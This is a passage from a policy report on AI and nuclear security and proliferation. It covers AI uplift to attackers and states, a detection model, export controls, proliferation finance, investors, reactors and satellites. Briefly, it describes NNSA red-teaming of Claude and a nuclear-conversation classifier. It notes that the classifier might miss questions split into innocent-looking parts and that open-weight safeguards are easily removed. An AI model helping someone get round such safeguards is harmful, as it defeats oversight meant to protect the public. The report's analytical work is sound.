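Sceptics reply that material, not knowledge, remains the main barrier. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building the most advanced AI, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental organisation, held a series of workshops for AI developers and nuclear security experts. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) takes the sceptics' view of malicious actors, and suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may deserve more attention than AI capabilities.

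The experts consulted for the VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) generally expected AI to help an attacker most in choosing a target and planning, because nuclear operators and regulators publish far more technical paperwork than a person could read. Some doubted that the newest models add much to this work, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. At the best-protected sites, the attacker would probably still have to get in physically. Lackner and Kara conclude that most of the burden will fall on the nuclear security community, partly because a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download.

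That conclusion suits AI companies, and the Forum paid for the workshops. It is still reasonable when applied to terrorists, who have no enrichment plant and would have to steal material. But the workshops considered only theft from and sabotage of nuclear facilities, so the conclusion does not address Allison and Herzog's point about states, which can produce their own material.

For states, the disagreement is over whether AI can make the production of fissile material easier to hide. Allison and Herzog note that enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large installations, while the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories. AI help with that final work would therefore come at a stage that inspectors already find hard to see. To make a programme much harder to detect, AI would have to help a state build a smaller or better-hidden production plant,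 or build one without foreign parts. Allison and Herzog think it may, but no published experiment has tested this.

The closest published evidence on tacit knowledge comes from biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September. It describes an exercise in which biologists worked with specialists in using language models to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of teams that included plant-disease experts, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. In separate tests on weapons, the model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as established figures. Users who knew enough to challenge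 it tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward. All of this work was done on paper, but it suggests that a model helps competent scientists move into a neighbouring field more than it helps a beginner. That would make AI more useful to a state with trained engineers than to a small group without them.

### What developers test and block

A private company can't easily test a model for nuclear weapons knowledge, because the people able to judge the answers work with secrets they aren't allowed to share. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains American warheads. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, that is, trying to get harmful answers from it. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive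 nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading AI model in a top-secret setting before.

After a year of such tests, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier, and asked the NNSA to check the results. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that by August 2025 the classifier was running on a limited share of Claude's traffic.

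In the test it caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Those figures are consistent only if about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so perhaps 80 or 90 were harmless. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3 or 4 percent. Almost every question about nuclear matters in real use is innocent, so at that rate false alarms would far outnumber the few harmful prompts.

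Anthropic found false alarms after it deployed the classifier. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This was a better test than the artificial prompts, but it does not show whether the classifier would catch a patient expert who splits a project into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could copy it.

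Anthropic's publications have since given less attention to nuclear weapons. The 2025 version of its safety policy set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still grouped the four. The July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), names only chemical and biological weapons in its weapons thresholds, and the September system card assesses only those two. OpenAI had already made a similar distinction in April 2025, when its framework kept formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research.

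The July policy does mention "weapons development", as one example under a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic said in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects of future models. But it tests for the threshold only in AI research, so the announcement gives no information about weapons work. These documents also don't show that the NNSA has stopped testing Claude, since it may be keeping its findings secret. Outsiders have no published measurement of how much the newest models could help a nuclear programme.

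### A model of hiding and detection

Allison and Herzog express their argument as a Relative Advantage Index, *P* − *D*, where *P* scores the technologies that help a state build a weapon in secret and *D* scores those that help outsiders detect it. For 2025 they set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 to reflect a general view that detection is ahead.

*P* then grows along a smooth curve:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

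Here *t* is the number of years since 2025 and *g* is the rate of growth. The curve flattens towards 120 because even excellent software can't remove the limits set by materials and physics. *D* rises in steps, since governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. It gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The chance of detecting a secret programme is:

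0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(*P* − *D*)))

This is almost 100 percent when detection is well ahead, 55 percent when the scores are level, and 10 percent when hiding is well ahead. They also assume 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, as if ten capable states each had a half-percent chance of starting a secret programme in any year.

A lead of about ten points moves the detection formula from one extreme to the other, so nearly all the risk falls in the years when hiding is ahead of detection. In each of those years, the expected number of attempts in the model is 0.05, and nine-tenths of them go undetected, which adds 0.045 to the total. In the slowest scenario, "Limited AI", hiding overtakes detection after 6.3 years. The remaining 3.7 years of the decade, at 0.045 per year, give the published figure of 0.17 undetected attempts.

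Allison and Herzog also model a "moonshot", in which governments quickly fund much better detection and *D* gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. In another variant, up to four times as many states start secret programmes once hiding is far ahead of detection.

| Scenario | Assumed doubling time | Hiding overtakes detection | Undetected attempts in ten years | With moonshot | With more states trying | With both |
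|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 1.44 attempts means a 76 percent chance of at least one. Allison and Herzog conclude from these results that early spending on detection works well if technology advances at a moderate pace. If AI advances very fast, they would put more weight on restricting the technology and on reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

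Much of that conclusion follows from the inputs. The moonshot can raise *D* to 82 at most, while *P* approaches 120, so hiding must eventually overtake detection. With slow AI, *P* reaches about 80 in year 10, and detection stays ahead for the decade but would fall behind about four months later. With the fastest AI, the moonshot delays the crossover by about four months. A higher ceiling for detection, or a lower one for hiding, would change the advice.

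Other inputs are just as open to question. The seven-month doubling time comes from observed progress in AI, but the paper does not measure whether a better AI model makes an enrichment plant harder to find. Allison and Herzog say they set the slope of the detection formula to match the IAEA's target detection rate of 90 percent, yet with the 2025 scores the formula makes detection almost certain. They support their rate of attempts with a count of secret programmes since 1991, which can include only those that were discovered.

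They also state that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fast scenarios. Their own formula gives a reduction of only about 6 percent, because the share of attempts missed would fall from 90 to 85 percent. The discrepancy matters because they recommend raising this minimum as one of the two most effective measures.

Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast, so the probabilities in the table are not estimates of what will happen. The model is useful for showing that timing matters. If hiding is improving quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier can help more than making it twice as large. Readers can change the numbers in a version that Allison and Herzog have put online.

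### AI as an aid to inspectors

Inspectors can use AI too. The body preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from explosions, combining seismic readings with sound waves in air and water and traces of radioactive material. The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring, including "digital twins", computer copies of a facility that inspectors can compare with the real one. Software can search surveillance video for anything unusual, and heat-sensing satellites may reveal a working reactor or enrichment plant. Allison and Herzog report that combining these heat images with AI shows early promise, but add that states disguise the signs.

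Lackner and Zarka expect AI to improve forged certificates but also to help security staff detect false credentials and find weak points in a supply chain. In a case like MKS, where licensing officials were given false customer names, software that compared applications with company registers and shipping records might have flagged a problem sooner.

All such searches are difficult because what they look for is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system examines 10,000 industrial sites, one of which hides a weapons programme, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Analysts would get about 100 false leads, plus the real one if the system detected it. They can check 100 leads against other intelligence, so the system would still be useful, but no government could accuse a country on the basis of a flag alone.

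Inspectors often have trouble adopting existing tools. According to Allison and Herzog, promising software can go unused for years while agencies check its reliability and states raise objections about sovereignty or commercial secrets. They propose a joint programme of governments, inspection bodies and technology companies, with prizes for new tools and a quick process for putting them into use. Even with better satellite images, the IAEA would still need permission to inspect buildings, and its wider inspection powers apply only in countries that have accepted them.

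### Export controls on AI models and chips

Governments have begun to apply export controls to AI itself. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, partly out of concern that they could help with weapons of mass destruction. The rule exempted models that developers had already published, and a new administration dropped it that May. Allison and Herzog want the Wassenaar Arrangement to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for weapons work, but licensing cannot recover copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

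On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were already in service. Access returned on 1 July. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page archiving the models' system card, records an export-control directive but gives no grounds for it, nuclear or otherwise. The case shows that the government can have a model withdrawn after release, but it is weak evidence of which risks concerned the government. The order could take effect at once because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls and can shut off access, which no company can do for weights it has given away.

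When the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and supercomputer parts to China in October 2022, it said that China used them to produce military systems "including weapons of mass destruction". It also cited faster military decision-making and human rights abuses. Nuclear weapons were therefore a small part of the case for the controls.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends these controls to remote use. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. Chinese AI laboratories had been using Nvidia chips abroad, which the older rules allowed. The rule is aimed at companies training large AI models, and it is connected with nuclear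 weapons mainly through the broader military concerns of 2022. It would not have affected the purchases that The Wall Street Journal traced to China's weapons laboratory, because those chips were already in the country.

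## Banks, investors and technology companies as sources of money

The money a weapons programme spends on chips, gauges and machine tools usually passes through firms that never handle the goods. Other financiers provide much larger sums to companies that build nuclear weapons, launch satellites or develop reactors. A bank that handles a payment must check the parties against sanctions lists and, in most countries, report suspicious transactions. A pension fund that owns shares in a missile maker usually has no comparable legal duty and follows its own policy. A venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young companies, often has a board seat and some say over whom the company hires and what it sells. Technology companies that contract for nuclear power are mainly customers, although some have also bought shares in reactor developers.

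### Banks and insurers that process trade

Proliferation finance is money or financial services that help an actor acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for countering it, as well as those for money laundering. FATF's Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has listed for their part in certain weapons programmes, and to stop anyone from providing them with funds. Since October 2020, FATF has also required countries, banks and some other businesses to assess their exposure to proliferation finance.

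That assessment can be narrow, because FATF defines the risk as the chance that someone breaches, evades or fails to apply the Recommendation 7 sanctions. Those sanctions covered only North Korea when FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) came out that June, so a bank could meet the standard without considering Pakistan's missile programme. UN sanctions on Iran came back into force that September, and FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* confirmed that Recommendation 7 covers them again. The American definition is much wider. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) counts Russia among the main threats and includes a passage on illicit fentanyl, because President Trump designated the drug a weapon of mass destruction in December 2025.

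FATF and its regional partners had rated 194 members by April 2025. Only 26 complied fully with Recommendation 7, and 89 complied partly or not at all. In a separate rating of results in practice, 16 percent of members received one of the top two grades, with 45 percent of FATF's own 38 members doing so and 10 percent of the rest. These ratings measure how well governments apply sanctions. There is no agreed estimate of how much money reaches weapons programmes.

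FATF groups evasion methods under four headings: using intermediaries, hiding who owns a company, moving money in virtual assets such as cryptocurrency, and abusing shipping. North Korea has raised billions of dollars through cyber theft, including $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in February 2025. A bank checking trade payments could not have detected that theft because it involved no purchase.

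Even when a purchase takes place, the bank sees very little of it. Most trade runs on open account, where the seller ships the goods and the buyer pays later by ordinary transfer. The bank sees two names, two accounts, an amount and perhaps an invoice number. If it has issued a letter of credit, a promise to pay the seller once the right documents arrive, its staff also read the invoice and the shipping papers. But an invoice might list only "pressure transducers, 50 pieces", and whether those need a licence depends on specifications that the bank doesn't have and its staff couldn't interpret. The price doesn't help either. Sihai Cheng, who supplied Iran's centrifuge programme, paid less than $2,000 for each of his transducers, a normal price for an industrial instrument.

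Banks therefore rely on sanctions screening and transaction monitoring. Screening software compares the parties to a payment with sanctions lists. It produces many false matches because names have several spellings and different people share them, and it misses any front company that no government has identified yet. Transaction monitoring looks for unusual payments, but a small purchase of industrial parts is not unusual. In FATF's public consultation, two-thirds of private-sector respondents named transaction monitoring as good practice, and half named sanctions screening.

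In several of FATF's cases, officials with access to the permit or the cargo caught the shipment. In 2021 the United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator noticed contradictions in the papers for a consignment of inverters, a controlled electrical device. The supposed seller traded mainly in nuts. The consignment was worth about $25,000, and the authorities froze three bank accounts holding about $9,500 in total. In 2020 Indian customs officers seized autoclaves, a type of pressure vessel with uses in missile motors, from a ship bound for Pakistan. The shipper had described them falsely, and a bank financing the cargo would have seen the same false description.

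Banks are better at detecting illicit trade when a government tells them whom to look for. In France, the financial intelligence unit published a warning about a businessman and his companies. Reports from banks then helped investigators trace American electronics that two French firms had bought for resale to a sanctioned company in Russia. Banks also seem to recognise a forbidden destination more easily than a forbidden item. American banks have filed more reports in response to a 2022 alert about exports to Russia and Belarus than to a 2023 alert about evasion of export controls worldwide. FATF explains that the Russian restrictions are broader and easier to recognise in the information banks receive.

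A UN panel of experts used to publish detailed reports, including names, on how North Korea evaded sanctions, until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024. The United States and other governments have since set up a monitoring team outside the UN. American banks have a further difficulty because so much world trade uses the dollar. A payment between two foreign companies may pass through a New York bank that has never dealt with the buyer or the seller, because its customer is another bank. The U.S. Treasury lists this arrangement, known as correspondent banking, among the country's main weaknesses.

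Insurers have different information about the same trade. A marine insurer knows the ship and can follow its route, so it may notice that the ship has stopped broadcasting its position near North Korea. But FATF's definition of a financial institution includes life insurers, not those that cover ships and cargo. Marine insurers must freeze a listed party's assets, as everyone must, but FATF's standards do not require them to report suspicions as banks do.

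At its June 2026 meeting, FATF (2026) approved a consultation on guidance for its stronger rule on the information that accompanies cross-border payments. Better information about payers and recipients should reduce false matches and make front companies a little easier to find. But a bank still couldn't tell from this information how accurate a pressure gauge is. The bank would need to see the export licence, or the licensing office would need to see the payment, and few countries routinely connect the two.

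### Investors in nuclear weapons makers

Investors in large defence companies know roughly what their money supports. The best-known count of these investors comes from *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026) found 301 banks, pension funds, insurers and asset managers with significant links to 25 companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons. The previous edition found 260. The investors among them held $709 billion in shares and bonds. Lenders, together with underwriters that help companies sell new shares and bonds, provided $300 billion.

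| Type of finance ($ billion) | Previous edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 508.1 | 697.4 | +37% |
| Bonds held | 5.5 | 11.8 | +116% |
| Loans | 205.3 | 207.6 | +1% |
| Underwriting | 64.6 | 92.1 | +43% |

Shares account for most of the total and most of the increase. Muñoz and Snyder record them at market value, so the figure rises with share prices even if nobody buys a share, and defence stocks did very well in this period. An investor who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company. Loans and newly issued securities provide the company with cash, but lending hardly grew.

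The study counts a financier's whole stake in a company, however small the nuclear part of the business. Airbus, for example, is on the list because it owns half of the firm that builds France's submarine-launched missiles and 37.5 percent of another that makes the country's nuclear cruise missile. Most of Airbus's €73.4 billion in annual revenue comes from other work, chiefly airliners, but the study's total includes all $43.7 billion of the Airbus shareholdings that the researchers found. Muñoz and Snyder acknowledge that not all the money goes to nuclear weapons. They argue that finance supports a company as a whole, and that even a loan for a civilian project frees other money. That argument is a reasonable basis for a list of financiers, but counting whole stakes makes the $709 billion total a poor measure of spending on nuclear weapons.

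The count includes investors only if they hold at least 0.5 percent of a company's shares or bonds. Airbus was worth roughly $165 billion in mid-2025, so an $800 million stake could have gone uncounted, while one adviser was included with $16 million spread over smaller holdings or issues. The count also includes every bank the researchers found in loan or underwriting deals since January 2023, and in some older loans. It omits government finance. The companies covered serve only five of the nine nuclear arsenals, because Russia and others use state-owned firms or publish too little information.

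Three American asset managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, hold nearly two-fifths of the $709 billion. They run large index funds, which buy every company in a stock market index. Much of this money is in weapons makers because they are in the index, without any fund manager having considered their nuclear work.

Campaigners want investors to exclude nuclear weapons makers. When the previous edition appeared, Muñoz reported in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the number of institutions involved had fallen by a quarter since the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021. A fall of a quarter to 260 implies a starting figure of about 350, so the latest count of 301 reverses about half of the fall. If the treaty had persuaded investors to leave, many changed their minds once governments began asking them to finance rearmament.

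Several investors have openly changed their policies on nuclear weapons makers. The Danish pension fund PFA used to exclude them and now allows investment in companies such as Airbus, Thales, BAE Systems and Boeing. Allianz said in March 2025 that it would allow nuclear weapons makers in funds it markets as sustainable. In December 2025 the European Commission limited the weapons that its sustainable-finance rules treat as unacceptable to landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons, although twelve European institutions had asked for a broader definition. Norway's parliament voted in November 2025 to suspend the ethical guidelines of the country's state pension fund during a review. The fund had excluded General Dynamics and L3Harris over nuclear weapons the year before.

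Exclusion may not change what companies do. If enough investors refuse to hold a share, its price should fall and raising money should cost the company more, but another investor usually buys at almost the same price. Weapons makers also sell to governments, which decide how many missiles they want and can pay more if a contractor's costs rise. An investor who sells gives up the right to vote and to question the board. Supporters of exclusion reply that stigma matters too. Arms companies lobbied hard for recognition as sustainable investments, which gives this argument some support because they probably wouldn't have done so if they thought the label was worthless.

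The cases that Muñoz and Snyder describe are less encouraging for campaigners, because neither shows a government getting fewer weapons. Jacobs Solutions, an American engineering company, left the main list after it spun off a business that helped run the Nevada nuclear test site. The business merged with another contractor, Amentum, which took Jacobs's place on the list, and the work in Nevada continued. The Indian conglomerate Larsen & Toubro has said since 2021 that it makes no nuclear weapons or delivery systems, but until at least March 2023 its website described a launch system it had designed and built for a nuclear-capable missile. Some investors still exclude the company because they can't tell what its current military work is for. Exclusion may have influenced how both companies wanted their work to be seen.

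### What a weapons exclusion misses

An investor who applies a strict exclusion can still own companies that affect nuclear risk. Muñoz and Snyder's main list includes only companies that contribute specifically to nuclear weapons, to missiles designed to carry them, or to the submarines that launch those missiles, so it leaves out computer makers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise delivered El Capitan, the supercomputer that American laboratories use to simulate warheads, in November 2024, and Atos builds similar machines for the French and British programmes. Muñoz and Snyder put both companies on a watchlist and advise investors to look at them more closely.

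Neither list includes any company for selling satellite images, location data or AI models, though all three can expose nuclear forces or distort what leaders know. A policy written around weapons can't easily cover these products, because most of their customers have nothing to do with the armed forces. In *Weapons, Dual Use tech and Financial Institutions*, a 2026 briefing for Shift, a non-profit that advises on business and human rights, Owens reports that banks and investors struggle to define a weapons company or to decide which components are critical. They find it even harder to say where dual-use technology begins and ends.

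A list of weapons companies can also include firms whose work makes an accident less likely. The watchlist includes Banda Group, which provides training and safety controls meant to prevent accidental detonation, and a joint venture that cleans up contamination at Los Alamos. Muñoz and Snyder state plainly what these firms do, and the entries fit their purpose of stigmatising nuclear weapons. An investor who aims to lower the chance of nuclear use would need a different list, and might want to finance some of the companies on the watchlist. The CROSS Capital Initiative's *Preventing Nuclear Catastrophe* (2020), a guide for investors, has a section on financing technology that reduces nuclear risk.

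### Venture capital in space and defence

A venture fund expects many of its companies to fail and makes its profit on the few that grow very quickly. It also has to sell its stakes within a limited time, often about ten years. Ayala Arboleda (2026), in *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector*, argues that this pressure can create nuclear risks through poor compliance, untested products and financial distress.

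Poor compliance is the most plausible risk. A young space company spends its money on engineers and may have nobody who knows export law well. Its products can still be sensitive, since a small rocket that puts a satellite in orbit uses much the same technology as a missile. Under American rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. A founder could therefore break the law unintentionally by showing such data to a foreign investor in a meeting.

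Investors who want quick growth may also push a company to promise too much and deliver its product before testing it properly. The consequences depend partly on how armed forces buy the product. In the past, a company built a satellite and handed it over, so the military still had it if the builder went bankrupt. Many newer companies keep control of their satellites and sell a service, which the customer could lose if the company ran out of money. For now, this risk barely affects the core of nuclear command. Ayala Arboleda notes that no satellite thought to carry launch orders or warn of missile attack is in low orbit, where the new companies have put their large constellations. That could change, and SpaceX has already launched missile-tracking satellites for the Pentagon.

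A failing start-up might illegally sell controlled technology to stay in business. The evidence for this is a recorded panel discussion in Geneva, and Ayala Arboleda names no company that has done it. His point about rushed products relies on an essay by Elke Schwarz, a critic of venture capital in defence. A 2024 SIPRI study of new space companies and missile technology provides better support for the compliance argument. The best-documented proliferation cases, such as the Khan network and MKS, involved small engineering firms, traders and the subsidiary of an established manufacturer, but no venture-backed companies.

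That record is only mildly reassuring, because a firm without compliance staff is unlikely to discover its own violations. A fair test would compare how often start-ups and older firms break export rules, adjusting for how much each exports and how closely officials watch them. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to worry about poor compliance, but the idea of a desperate seller is still a hypothesis.

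Some venture money comes with more supervision. A&O Shearman's *Dual use technologies offer attractive defense entry point for private capital firms* describes how government-linked funds such as In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, take small stakes in young companies and may receive broad rights in return. These can include a board observer, access to information and a right to negotiate future uses of the technology. Start-ups have also helped make large, resilient satellite constellations affordable. Ayala Arboleda concludes that private companies are neither stabilising nor destabilising in themselves, and calls for better governance and more openness.

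### Reactors for data centres

AI has led some technology companies to back nuclear power. Data centres need electricity at all hours, and Goldman Sachs expects their demand to rise by 160 percent by 2030. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart, and Amazon invested in X-energy, which is developing small reactors. According to the Carnegie Endowment, such customers matter because they need the power and have plenty of money. The uncertain payoff of large nuclear projects had scared off private investors, so utilities usually built the plants with public funds and recovered the cost through regulated prices.

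Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that the danger lies in the technology companies' timetable. The paper was published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The industry wants between five and fifty gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but a large conventional reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that because nobody can build reactors that fast, the pressure falls on the regulators who approve them. In May 2025 an American executive order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider two long-standing principles of radiation protection: that any dose carries some risk, and that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. The order had motives besides AI, so the companies are one of several sources of this pressure.

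They also object to using language models to draft licensing documents, because engineers find out whether their plant is safe by writing the safety case. They see a conflict of interest when an AI company buys part of the firm that will supply its power. The company then has reason to want a quick licence both as an owner and as a customer, and may be slow to ask whether the developer is ready to run a reactor.

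These arguments are mostly about accidents, and the link to nuclear weapons is less direct. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that drafting tools will give AI models access to sensitive nuclear data, which a hostile state could extract. They add that weak control over such data would make it harder for governments to keep their promises about peaceful use.

*Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (Lovering and Tariq, 2026) responds to different critics, who worry about selling small reactors to unstable countries. More than thirty countries have nuclear power plants and nine have nuclear weapons, and most states that wanted a bomb built a separate military programme. A conventional reactor uses uranium enriched to less than 5 percent and many small designs need between 5 and 20 percent, while a weapon needs about 90 percent. A buyer would have to build an enrichment plant to bring the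 fuel to that level. American exporters also need an agreement in which the buyer accepts IAEA inspections and limits on enrichment and reprocessing.

The gap is narrower than those percentages suggest, because most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. Producing a kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units, if the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. Reaching 5 percent uses about 150 of those units, and reaching 20 percent about 177. A state that already had fuel at 20 percent could reach 90 percent with roughly a twelfth of the work, in a much smaller plant. Lovering and Tariq respond to this kind of concern by arguing that newcomers will import their fuel from established suppliers under safeguards. That is probably right for most of them, so inspectors have to watch stocks of the new fuel more closely than they watch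 ordinary reactor fuel.

They are too confident in inspection. They write that Iran's and North Korea's violations came to light immediately, but Iran had been building its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret before an exile group exposed it in 2002. They acknowledge that nobody has yet deployed small reactors in a politically unstable country, so they can't guarantee how the plants would fare there.

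The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A reactor beside an American data centre does not help a new country acquire nuclear weapons, and the concerns there are radiation safety and the regulator's independence. Proliferation becomes a serious question if technology companies pay to prove a design that others then sell abroad, especially if demand for its fuel leads more countries to enrich uranium themselves. Guerra and Khlaaf say little about this scenario, and Lovering and Tariq consider it unlikely.

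### What an investor would have to ask

*Due Diligence for Advanced Nuclear Technology Companies* (2021), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, is a specialised guide for investors in reactor developers. For satellites, data and AI, the nearest equivalent is human rights due diligence, in which a financier looks for serious harm to people that its clients might cause. Barclays already names weapons and dual-use technology as a priority in this work. But a satellite company could easily pass a human rights review and still sell images that make a nuclear-armed state fear that its missiles are vulnerable, so an investor concerned with nuclear risk would have to start from what a product could do.

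| If the company sells | An investor would ask |
|---|---|
| Equipment, materials or technical software | Which products are on a control list, or just below its thresholds? Who outside the sales office confirms that a customer is real, and can that person stop an order? |
| Satellite images, communications, location data or drones | Could a customer use the product to find, disrupt or attack nuclear forces? Does any armed force depend on it for both nuclear and conventional work? |
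| Analysis or AI software | Could its output reach people who warn leaders or plan nuclear operations? Who has tested it with false or missing data? |
| Reactors or reactor fuel | What level of enrichment does the fuel need, who supplies it, and who takes it back? Does the design let inspectors account for the material? |

Any young company should also have to say who would get its designs, source code and stock if it failed, and whether armed forces that rely on its service would have time to replace it.

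Companies will often give investors incomplete answers. Owens reports that weapons-related companies cite secrecy when financiers ask who their customers are, and that large technology companies often see no commercial reason to talk to financiers. Some of the secrecy is genuine, since a supplier may not know, and may have no right to know, that its product is used in a nuclear command system. The investor could still ask whether the company has asked its government customer about such use, and whether the contract requires the customer to disclose it.

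Banks and investors need to question a company more than once. Owens finds that banks do most of their checking when they take on a client, but a start-up's technology, customers and sales channels may all change after that. A first military contract, a new foreign distributor or a change of owner would each be a good reason to repeat the questions. A venture fund can write this requirement into the deal and withhold the next round of money until it has the answers. An index fund can't do the same because it already owns the shares and has no further funding to withhold.

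## Satellites that serve nuclear and other users at once

American nuclear forces rely on satellites that also serve conventional forces and, in some cases, the public. An enemy that attacked one of these satellites to win a conventional war could then face a nuclear threat. How likely that is depends on what the satellite does, who controls it, and how easily other satellites could take over its work. Investors who back a satellite company may not know whether nuclear forces will one day depend on it.

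### What nuclear forces need from space

Most current American missile-warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over one spot on Earth. A handful can watch most of the planet from there. The satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so commanders in a regional war also use them to alert missile defences.

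The United States relies mainly on six AEHF satellites for protected communications. Each weighs more than six tons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Brings Acquisition Reforms to New Nuclear Command and Control Program*. Wilson and Rumbaugh (2023), in *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space*, explain that these satellites can send missile launch centres and submarines slow signals designed to get through in a nuclear war, and can also send much faster signals to conventionally armed ships and reconnaissance aircraft.

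Navigation satellites help missile submarines fix their position, and surveillance satellites help planners judge threats and choose targets. GPS is the most widely shared system. Its satellites guide cars and conventional bombs, and carry sensors that locate nuclear explosions.

A nuclear force could work for some time without new images or navigation signals, but losing warning or communications could matter within minutes. The debate about escalation is therefore mostly about warning and communications satellites.

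### How a conventional attack could turn nuclear

Acton's "misinterpreted warning" is easiest to follow through an imagined war between Russia and NATO. As Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, describe the danger, events might go like this:

1. Russia attacks American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past the defences in Europe.
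2. Washington knows that Russia would also want to blind it before a nuclear strike, and cannot tell which purpose the attack serves.
3. Washington tries to protect its remaining satellites by bombing anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia, or it threatens to use nuclear weapons.
4. Moscow, which never meant to start a nuclear war, now fears for its own nuclear forces.

Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls the first step an "incidental attack" because the damage to nuclear command is a side effect. He thinks such attacks are becoming more likely and more dangerous because conventional and cyber weapons are improving and armed forces share more of their command systems. The United States has also cut spare capacity to save money, and all three big powers are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on command systems.

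The second step is the most open to doubt, because Washington would have other information. Ground radars could show whether missiles were on their way. If none arrived within half an hour, fear of an attack already under way should fade, though fear that Russia was preparing one could last much longer.

Acton also describes a danger that could arise even if American leaders understood Russia's intentions correctly. American strategy includes plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them all, which planners call damage limitation. Finding mobile missiles requires satellites. If the United States were losing those satellites, its leaders might conclude that they had to act soon or give up the option. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window". A Russian assurance that the attack on the satellites was purely conventional would not remove this pressure, because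 the United States would still lose them.

American attacks on Russian satellites could create similar risks. If the United States deploys long-range conventional gliders, satellites will probably be Russia's best means of detecting them, so Washington would have a reason to attack those satellites. Acton and colleagues think that after such an attack Moscow might begin preparing its missiles for launch, so that it could fire quickly if its radars failed or detected an incoming nuclear strike.

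They also report that few officials in Russia or China consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk. The Russian contributors to the 2017 volume by Acton and colleagues attribute this to a deep-rooted belief that escalation is always deliberate. Someone who holds that belief is more likely to interpret an ambiguous attack as planned.

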